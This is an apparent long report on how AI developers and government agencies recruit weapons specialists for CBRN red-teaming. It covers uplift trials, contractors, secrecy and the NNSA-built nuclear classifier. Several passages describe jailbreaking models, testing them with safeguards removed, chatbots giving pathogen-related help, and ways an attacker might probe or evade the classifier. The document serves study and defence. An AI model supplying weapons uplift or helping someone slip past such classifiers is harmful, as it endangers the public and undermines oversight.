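# Weapons specialists on AI red teams: recruitment, secrecy and vetting

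## Why AI developers want testers with weapons experience

A red team is a group of people who test a system by acting as someone who wants to misuse or break it. Companies that develop large AI models and the government institutes that check those models run red teams for many kinds of harm, from fraud to hacking. One kind of red team tries to find out whether a model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, preferably before the public gets the model.

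Since 2023 AI developers have looked for people who can do this in biodefence consultancies, nuclear laboratories, arms inspectorates and bomb disposal units, where software companies seldom recruit. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its technology. A spokesperson said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its models before release. "Weapons specialist" is a loose name for these recruits, most of whom have spent their careers on defence, inspection or disposal.

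### What a CBRN red team does

The work begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would need and in what order they would have to get it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company had to decide with biosecurity experts at this stage which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and consistent a model must be before it meaningfully helps an attacker. Causing harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer is little evidence that a model is dangerous.

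An ordinary software tester can list frightening topics, but very few people know at which step attempts to build a weapon usually fail. A model that helps with that step is a greater concern than one that recites all the others. The knowledge needed isn't only scientific. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the specialist firm Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited one panel of experts to assess the science and another to assess whether an attacker would get caught.

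Next the team writes its questions. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* compares this to writing exams for students. In 2023 the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote several dozen questions for Anthropic, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). Writing the marking scheme takes as much expertise as writing the questions. For a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), two outside influenza researchers helped Nemesys decide what a marker should look for and how much each item should count. Because a complete marking scheme for a weapons plan is close to being a plan itself, they also had to keep the finished scheme from becoming an information hazard. An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it reached the wrong people.

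Probing the model is the step that best suits software testers. Models refuse many dangerous requests, and few scientists have learned to get round the refusals ("jailbreaking"). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that most expert red teamers may be unable to judge how harmful a biology answer is, and that most biologists have no practice in exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI therefore pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests. In 2023 Anthropic had its biosecurity experts learn to jailbreak the model themselves, in a project that took more than 150 hours.

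The results also depend on which version of the model the testers use. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing without safeguards gives a developer an idea of what the model can do, while testing the finished product shows whether the safeguards hold. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a single try shows very little, so Gryphon's staff asked each question at least ten times. Casagrande wrote that the models of 2023 often made things up but got almost every question right at least some of the time.

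Someone then has to judge the answers, and the specialist is hardest to replace at this step because a wrong answer can sound right. In a harmless example, a student sets a bottle of Tris, a common laboratory solution for holding acidity steady, to pH 8.0 at room temperature and leaves it in the cold room overnight. The next morning it reads 8.6, because the pH of Tris rises as it cools. The student need only set the pH at the temperature where she means to use the solution. A model might instead explain that the solution absorbed carbon dioxide from the air, and advise a fresh batch with a tighter cap. This is plausible because carbon dioxide does dissolve in water and change its pH, but it makes water more acidic, so the reading should have gone down.

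To a software tester, a correct explanation of how to prepare Tris, a common laboratory buffer, and an incorrect one look equally fluent and confident. Someone who has prepared it a hundred times sees the mistake immediately. In a weapons test, a tester without relevant experience can raise a false alarm by taking nonsense for knowledge, or pass a dangerous model by missing a correct detail.

Using another AI model to do the marking has not solved this. Microsoft's red team found that AI graders work well for spotting hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, where it had to bring in specialists (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Eighteen months later, Gupta and colleagues still used human markers and suggested AI only for a first pass that experts would then check. But human markers need more expertise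 as models improve, because, as Ahmad and colleagues had already warned, the more capable the model, the more a person must know to judge the risk in what it writes. Pannu (2025) has since told a US House committee that some models now outperform expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, so even expert markers may score lower than the model they are marking.

Developers want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with other available means. Even a correct answer from a model may add nothing to what a person could find in a library. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 participants with little or no relevant training to write attack plans on paper, some with an unreleased model and some with only an internet search engine. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing how the participant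 had produced it, and a further expert stepped in where two markers disagreed widely.

The experts rated some of the model-assisted plans in all four fields as reaching expert-level instruction, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. But the model's help met the study's bar for material uplift only in the radiological field. That bar required a gain that was both statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range. If the team had looked only at the quality of the instruction, it would have reported a problem in all four fields.

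The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion. The small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing AI model. Participants scored 6.6 on average with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, so on that evidence Beam gave novices less help than Kimi K3 did.

The last step is advice on safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how such advice changed a design at OpenAI. The company worked with biology and security experts to map out how misuse would unfold, and concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained work with an AI system. It therefore focused on detecting patterns of prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every question that might be dangerous. Specialists can also help engineers build classifiers, programs that label a conversation as harmless or concerning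 so that the company can block or review it. After the radiological finding, Amazon added training examples aimed at the weak points and updated its content filter. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Where the specialists come from

Few people have worked in offensive programmes, which made such weapons for use. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so even its youngest veterans are now close to eighty. The Soviet programme continued in secret for about two more decades. Treaties now ban biological and chemical weapons for nearly every state. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the US laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia still employ people who work on the arsenal every day.

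| Background | What they know | How secret it is |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans of offensive programmes | How a state made and fielded these weapons, and what went wrong | Much of it still classified |
| Defence laboratory staff | How dangerous agents behave; detection, protection and treatment | Mixed: much published research, but classified work on weak points in defences |
| Nuclear weapons laboratory staff | Warhead design, materials and maintenance | The most tightly held, under a legal category of its own |
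| Arms inspectors | What a hidden programme looks like: purchases, buildings, cover stories | Confidentiality rules of the inspecting body |
| Bomb disposal officers | How improvised devices work and why they fail | Police and military manuals closed to the public |
| Academic virologists | How to grow and handle viruses, and why experiments fail | Mostly published; some held back by custom |

Some recruiters accept people without a weapons background. The Google DeepMind advertisement accepts a doctorate in nuclear engineering, but asks physicists to also have experience at a weapons laboratory or at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) asks for at least five to eight years in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and lists time at the Organisation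 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or the International Atomic Energy Agency, the two main inspection bodies, as a plus. In the Amazon study, technical experts could qualify through a doctorate in the field, weapons expertise or, for radiological and nuclear questions, decades of technical work at a reactor. Operational experts included people with long careers in the military, intelligence or the police.

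Employers hope practitioners will bring tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing and hard to write down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the subtle visual cues that show a chemist or biologist how a reaction is going, and the parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down. There is dispute over how much a lack of tacit knowledge still stops attackers. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier.

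### Knowledge that testers may not share

Specialists who know more about weapons may be free to share less of what they know. Some of that knowledge is classified, meaning that a government restricts it by law to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. A clearance, which the government grants after an investigation, allows a person to see classified information up to a given level. US nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it and even if no official has marked it as classified.

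A retired warhead designer is worth hiring for her judgement of a model's answers about warheads, but she may have to withhold it. She could reveal a secret by explaining why an answer is wrong, or confirm one by marking it right. Even a score out of ten could tell her colleagues something they have no clearance to know. The law gives a virologist more freedom, but contracts with earlier employers and the customs of the field can keep a virologist quiet too.

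Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Casagrande gave the US Senate only a summary of "what can be shared publicly", and Anthropic described the details of its 2023 biology findings as highly sensitive.

When specialists do share what they know, a red team's files may come to hold a threat model, the questions that matter most, a model's answers with its safeguards off, and an expert's corrections to those answers. Together these could save an attacker much of the work that makes such weapons hard to build. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can create information hazards, and call for strict control over who sees the results. Foreign spies target AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. People with authorised access could also cause harm, on purpose or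 by mistake. OpenAI lists an insider-risk programme among its protections for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A red team's notes take up far less space than model weights, and an expert can remember a good part of what the notes contain.

### Four arrangements

Developers have tried four ways of getting the expertise without taking on all of the danger, and some use several at once.

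A developer can contract a specialist firm, as Anthropic did with Gryphon and Amazon with Nemesys. The firm finds the experts, designs the exercise and reports the results. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes one nuclear exercise in which eight experts built and refined plans over six hours. Contracting suits a company that needs experts for a few days a year. But these firms, including Nemesys, serve many clients, so they can accumulate sensitive material that an individual developer avoids holding.

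Governments can do the testing themselves. NNSA specialists have clearances and can check a model's answers against classified information, which a company's own staff generally cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) also test models for developers. Anthropic concedes that governments know things about the plans and intentions of would-be attackers that companies don't. But when a government does the testing, a developer may learn that its model has a problem without learning exactly what the problem is.

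A company gets the most use out of specialists by hiring them as employees. The holder of the Anthropic post would write threat models, design tests, help engineers build detection systems and respond when a real user asks for something dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)* describes a job that includes briefing executives on whether to release a model. In-house hiring also concentrates the most knowledge within the company, but it means the company is evaluating its own work. Ahmad and colleagues give this as a reason to bring in outsiders, whose independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

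Those outsiders can be individuals, such as a scientist whom the company hires as an adviser or anyone who takes up a bounty, a public offer of payment for breaking a model's safeguards. They usually sign a confidentiality agreement, a private contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn. The agreement doesn't involve a government background investigation, and the tester afterwards returns to a laboratory or business with its own interests. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives such people an unfair head start over their rivals.

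## Gryphon Scientific and Anthropic, 2023: contracting a former UN inspector's firm

Anthropic began by contracting Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, early in 2023 to red-team its models for biological risk. Rocco Casagrande, a founder of the firm, had a doctorate in biology from MIT and had led a team at a Boston biotechnology company that built detectors for biological agents. According to his biography on a lecture website, *Rocco Casagrande*, he also took part in more than 50 UN weapons inspections in Iraq between December 2002 and March 2003 and was chief of the inspectors' biological analysis laboratory.

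Much of an inspector's work is judging what ordinary equipment could do. In 2003, MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says* covered a talk in which Casagrande used Iraqi breweries as his example, because a plant that makes beer can also grow bacteria. His team asked whether a brewery really made beer, whether its equipment was laid out for brewing, and whether it could have served a weapons programme anyway. Chatbot testers face a similar problem, because most of what a chatbot can explain about viruses is useful to honest biologists.

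Gryphon had also advised government officials for about two decades. According to Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, the US National Institutes of Health commissioned the firm to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. For the AI work, Gryphon used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

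### Gryphon's questions and experiments

Most of what the public knows about the project comes from Casagrande's written statement to a Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Gryphon's staff traced the path to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to using it, and wrote questions about the critical gaps in knowledge along that path. The statement doesn't include the questions or any scores, and it doesn't name any pathogens. The team's later work for Amazon gives some idea of how the answers may have been scored. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, the evaluators judged each answer on its scientific accuracy and usefulness to someone who wanted to do harm, then probed further where an answer worried them.

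Casagrande reported that the models could give accurate and detailed help at every step. They could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training, and help people with less training choose materials and fix failed procedures. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common problems with the virus about as well as a postdoc. Probably only someone with that experience could have made this judgement, but it is one person's opinion about one virus.

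To assess the trend, Gryphon also worked with the developers to test versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions and 10,000 repetitions. Ten tries are too few to distinguish a model that is right 2% of the time from one that is right 5% of the time, but in 10,000 tries the first would give about 200 correct answers and the second about 500. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later models able to give real help might already be available.

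To measure uplift, which this work had not done, Gryphon ran a controlled experiment with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and others with only the internet. Casagrande told the Senate that the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and suggested that the models might have made too many errors to help with the science, or that the researchers didn't yet know how to use them well.

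RAND's final report concluded in January 2024 that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. The Senate had heard a more worrying account of the experiment a month earlier. But the final result isn't strong evidence of safety, because RAND recruited only 15 groups and a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) pointed out the study's limitations in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argued against treating the findings as conclusive. Casagrande named the lack of a sufficiently large comparison as a major shortcoming.

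Anthropic hired Gryphon a second time to map the kinds of misuse that its models should refuse to help with. The firm held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who looked well beyond pandemics. Their list included damage to ecosystems and to industries that depend on biology, unauthorised access to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the use of a model to reconstruct passages removed from a sensitive scientific document. Red teams that publish redacted reports face the same risk of reconstruction.

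### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its own account in July 2023 without naming Gryphon. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) named the firm in November and reported that Anthropic would not comment further on the findings. The experts spent 150 hours or more over six months, which is about six hours a week, or roughly one person's working month in total. They used a secure interface built for the purpose, without the monitoring and enforcement tools applied to public users.

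Anthropic's account sounds less alarming than Casagrande's. The company wrote that current models could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge, but not often in most of the areas it studied. Casagrande told the Senate that the models got almost every question right at least sometimes. Both can be true, but the frequency of good answers matters as much as the best answer, because a novice who receives one good answer among nine bad ones has no easy way to pick it out. Both accounts also mention exceptions where the models were right often or nearly always, and those would concern a red team most.

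Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who already had internet access, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It judged that both effects were probably small in 2023 but growing, and worried that the danger could become real within two or three years. It had also seen signs that bigger models were more capable, and thought access to software tools could help them further.

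Anthropic reported that fairly simple changes in training helped the model distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and that classifiers made it harder for an attacker to collect the series of correct answers they would need. The company put both into its public model but published no figures on how much either helped.

Some specialists doubted that the threat was so near. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes, told Semafor that each step towards a biological weapon needs different, highly trained people, and that a model can't replace what they learn from laboratory work. Gryphon's questions couldn't settle this disagreement because they didn't test what a reader could do in a laboratory with a model's explanations.

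These results all concern the models of 2023. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, after the model did better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. In 2026 the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, still could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to MCNAIR, that conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming by people.

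### The box of test tubes

In April 2023, while Anthropic's biology project was still under way, Casagrande carried a black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the box as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, correctly assembled, might have started a pandemic. The date comes from the Bloomberg podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*.

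Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had prepared the tubes. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen and got accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took the box to the meeting. The newspaper doesn't name the colleague, but the other details match.

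Accounts disagree about which chatbot recommended the ingredients. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, writes that it was Claude. ChatGPT is more likely, because the New York Times spoke to Esvelt, who had questioned the chatbot. Later writers may have merged the story of the box with that of Gryphon's tests. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, write that the chatbot behind the recipe also gave advice on carrying out an attack, which closely resembles what Gryphon found in its red-teaming.

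The box was a good way to warn a government. Officials could see that a chatbot's advice had led to real materials, and nobody had to publish the recipe. Esvelt and other scientists worry that news coverage of such risks could itself guide an attacker, which showing a sealed box in a closed meeting avoids.

The box showed that a specialist could get a correct shopping list from a chatbot and obtain what was on it. That was worth knowing in 2023, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do. Hiebert writes that the stunt confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction, but it did not, because the person asking the questions was an expert who could recognise a good answer, and nobody assembled the pieces.

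It is hard to say how much the box changed policy. That autumn the White House issued an executive order calling for safeguards against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, but by then OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic's chief executive had all raised similar concerns. The warning didn't lead to a complete fix. When New York Times reporters tried a standard jailbreak nearly three years later, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus.

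A private warning also has to be repeated when the officials who heard it leave, whereas their successors could look up a published report. Several leading biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025, including the National Security Council's top scientist in the field, and The New York Times reported that the government had not replaced them. A White House official replied that some staff at the council and at several agencies still worked on biodefence. By August 2026 OpenAI was briefing the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

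### Deloitte, Nemesys and Amazon

In April 2024, the consultancy Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and would take on its team. Edwards (2024) reported that the companies had not disclosed the price and planned to develop AI applications through a Deloitte programme for federal health work. Anthropic's original testers now worked for a very large company with many other clients, which presumably also held any records their contracts had let them keep.

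Anthropic continued the relationship when it tested Claude Opus 4. It ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists no such trial for the other six. Two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants for Anthropic's trial, and Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. In 2023 Gryphon had written the questions, put them to the model and judged the answers. Splitting the work among several suppliers can limit how many people see all of it, but it also leaves fewer outsiders who know enough to object to the design.

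Amazon has divided its testing by subject. For the first Nova models, Deloitte tested biology with 30 questions, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University tested chemistry, and Nemesys Insights tested radiological and nuclear risks. Nemesys later also tested biology for the Nova Premier model, choosing 120 prompts and having three experts blind-score each response, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* by Amazon's Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025).

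The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, and the experts had marked 44 of those as ones it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. In the abstract of the same report, Krishna and colleagues declare the model safe for public release. The two statements are consistent because a model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. But the abstract doesn't mention that the model answered those 44 questions.

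For the next, much larger exercise, Nemesys recruited nearly 800 participants to test Nova 2.0 Lite. This came close to the large comparison that Casagrande had found lacking in 2023. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the model stayed below the overall threshold but gave meaningful help with the technical side of radiological attack plans, and that Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

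Amazon's account of this study is one paragraph long and doesn't give the size of the effect. Krishna and colleagues write that the low results in chemistry, biology and nuclear weapons confirm that Amazon's existing safeguards work, which is more than the results support. Low results could equally mean that the model didn't know enough to help, in which case the safeguards had little to block.

### What a contractor can and can't offer

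The best argument for contractors is that a developer can hire an experienced team within weeks. A firm with two decades of government biosecurity work already has skilled staff and some practice in protecting sensitive material. Some firms also have equipment that no software company would want to own. On its *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* page, Signature Science offers to run uplift studies in its own laboratories and to test a model's biological designs at the bench.

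Developers seem to assume that these specialists have been vetted. Amazon says it chose its partners for their standing in the industry, their work for other AI developers and their contributions to standards. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* doesn't list security clearances or background checks among the reasons. Contractors may well do such checks, particularly if they have government clients, but a developer that doesn't ask about them is relying on the contractor's reputation.

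Some distance from the developer is also useful. Casagrande told the Senate that he was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could do, and Nemesys gave Amazon unflattering findings, which Amazon deserves credit for publishing. But Amazon set the threshold, hired the firm that measured the model against it, and wrote the report announcing the result. A contractor that disagreed with the summary would have to consider whether objecting publicly could lose it the next contract, and perhaps contracts with other developers, since Amazon treats work for its competitors as a qualification.

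In 2023, Anthropic wrote that this kind of red-teaming requires trusted third parties and strong information security, and that new, impartial organisations should sit between developers and the government to carry out national security tests. A consultancy paid by a developer can be trustworthy and careful with secrets, but it is hard to call impartial. Contracts could make the firm more independent by giving it the right to publish its own summary, with the dangerous details removed, whether or not the client likes the conclusion.

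That right would not help with knowledge the contractor doesn't have. Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies and the organisations advising them lack the classified intelligence needed to understand what states and terrorist groups are attempting, and that this is partly why they concentrate on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus. Governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson want joint teams whose members have clearance to see both.

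## Leaving the testing to government specialists: the US nuclear agency and the UK AI Security Institute

In the nuclear field, the US government has a clear advantage over any contractor because most people with both the knowledge and the clearances work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) or its laboratories. In April 2024, Anthropic brought in NNSA to test Claude, and the agency's experts kept most of their findings to themselves. Anthropic later explained that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that it is hard for a private company to evaluate the risk alone.

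### Taking the model to the experts

Gryphon's biologists tested Claude through an interface that Anthropic had built for them. A warhead specialist can't safely ask serious questions that way. To find out whether a model can finish a piece of classified reasoning, she has to type in the beginning, which could end up in the company's logs. Under the law on Restricted Data, a correct answer may also be secret as soon as the model writes it.

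NNSA's staff therefore worked with Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, which has no connection to the public internet and is open only to people with the right clearance. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a Top Secret environment.

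The testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. They tested whether someone could misuse the models for nuclear purposes, including weapons development. The pilot was due to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the country needed to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. President Biden had called for more such work in October 2024, in a memorandum asking the Energy Department (NNSA's parent) and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

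Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, although it said it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public doesn't know how many people took part, how many questions they asked or whether Claude ever came close to revealing a secret. After the biology tests of 2023, Casagrande could tell the Senate that the models had dismayed him, but the public got no such assessment of the nuclear tests.

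### A list that engineers without clearance could read

After a year of testing, NNSA's staff had a good idea of which conversations should worry a developer, but they couldn't hand over their transcripts. Instead they gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a nuclear weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see.

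Central banks do something similar with banknotes. A shop assistant learns to check the watermark, the hologram and the raised print, while the bank keeps some other features secret. The assistant can turn away most forgeries without knowing the secret features, and forgers can't learn them by getting a job in a shop. But the assistant doesn't know how many good forgeries are already in the till, and someone has to send the notes to the bank to find out.

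Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a classifier to label nuclear conversations as they happened. To test it, the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels. The company then refined the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

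Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to release classified questions and Anthropic did not have to show its users' conversations to a government agency. Anthropic described these limits on sharing information between a security agency and a private company as a harder problem than the engineering.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described its purpose as distinguishing scientists asking about reactors from spies seeking weapons secrets. Anthropic was already using it to monitor part of Claude's traffic. The company also promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

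Little of what is shared through the Forum is likely to reach outsiders quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on this subject can create attention hazards as well as information hazards. An attention hazard arises when publicity points wrongdoers to an idea they might otherwise have overlooked. The Forum therefore releases material on the subject only after specialists have reviewed it.

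### What 96% accuracy means

The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its two possible kinds of mistake, missing a prompt about nuclear weapons and flagging a harmless one, have very different consequences. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, so it missed about one in twenty, and it flagged none of the harmless ones.

From these percentages one can work out roughly what the test contained. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, and an overall error rate of 3.8% is consistent with a miss rate of 5.2% only if weapons prompts made up nearly three-quarters of the set. For a set of about 315 prompts, the counts would have been close to these:

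| | Weapons prompts (about 230) | Harmless prompts (about 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 218 | 0 |
| Not flagged | about 12 | about 85 |

Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching, medicine or research. About 85 harmless prompts are too few to establish that, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about 43% of the time.

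An error rate of one in a hundred would matter a great deal in real use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose 100,000 people discuss these subjects with Claude and ten of them want to build a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 students, engineers and people worried by the news, and someone would have to tell the two groups apart.

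Something like this happened on a small scale after Anthropic deployed the classifier. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake. The mistake also shows that the test prompts were easier than real traffic, which the company acknowledged when it called real conversations more complex and surprising.

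The twelve or so misses are harder to interpret because they are unlikely to be independent. If the list leaves out some route to a weapon, the classifier may miss every question about that route, however many a person asks. If each question instead had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, hardly anyone could ask five in a row unnoticed, and a person who wants to build a weapon would probably ask many.

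In real use, the classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts that members of Anthropic's own red team sent Claude during routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts because the testers weren't writing for the classifier. But their prompts were still meant to look concerning, and a careful attacker would try to look like a student.

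### What nobody was in a position to check

NNSA knows which conversations are dangerous but, as Anthropic describes the arrangement, doesn't see what Claude's users write. Anthropic's report that the classifier performed well in real use therefore relies on the judgement of its own staff, who can see the conversations. They have read the list but not the findings behind it, so they don't know everything that makes a nuclear conversation dangerous. They decided for themselves that the flagged conversations about the Middle East were harmless, which was easy to judge, but some other conversations will be harder.

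Anthropic doesn't learn which questions NNSA's experts asked in the secure environment, which of Claude's answers alarmed them, or which signs they left off the list because including them would give something away. If Claude combined several public facts into a piece of secret physics, Anthropic's engineers might see only a vaguely worded indicator. The restriction helps protect secrets, because engineers can't leak what they have never heard and a spy who gets into the company's computers won't find it there.

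Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so the test measures how well the classifier agrees with the agency's list. If the agency left something off, the test prompts probably left it out too, and the score would stay high. Repeated rounds of correction make this weakness worse if the final score comes from prompts already used in earlier rounds. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company kept a fresh set of prompts for the final test.

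NNSA could improve on this fairly simply by copying the classifier into its secure environment, running it on classified prompts that Anthropic has never seen, and reporting only the percentage it caught. Anthropic would then learn how often the classifier failed without seeing the prompts. If the classifier caught 95% of the artificial prompts and 60% of the secret ones, both sides would know that the list needed work.

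A nuclear classifier can be useful even though Claude learned mostly from public text and a model that has never seen classified data can't recite it. Public facts can add up to something that the government treats as secret, and only people who know the secret can tell when that has happened. The classifier is also useful when the model can't help at all, because the company learns something about a user who keeps asking how to build a bomb.

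Secrets could also leak through the AI systems themselves. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data creates a new proliferation risk, and that weak control over such information could help states that lack the know-how. The report mainly criticizes the use of AI to write safety and licensing documents for nuclear plants, which requires giving a model the plant's records.

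Red-teaming is less exposed to this danger. Testing a finished model doesn't change it, so Claude would not have learned secrets from NNSA's questions unless someone later used the transcripts for training. The classifier is more exposed because the government had to share it for it to be useful. It encodes roughly what NNSA considers alarming, and an attacker who could send it thousands of questions might recover part of that information. Sharing it with more companies would protect more chatbots but also give an attacker more places to probe it.

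Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, avoided some of the secrecy when it worked with OpenAI on biology. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study of whether GPT-4o, a model that can handle speech and images as well as text, helped people with real laboratory work. GPT-4 had given mild uplift in earlier written tests, but writing about an experiment is much easier than doing one. The researchers planned to have experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure made up of standard laboratory tasks, with harmless materials standing in for dangerous ones. Such a study contains little that needs to be kept secret, but someone must then argue that skill with the harmless procedure carries over to the dangerous one. It's also hard to see what the nuclear equivalent would be, because the most sensitive steps in warhead design have no harmless version that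 students practise.

### The partnership after February 2026

A dispute unrelated to red-teaming caused trouble for the nuclear work. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

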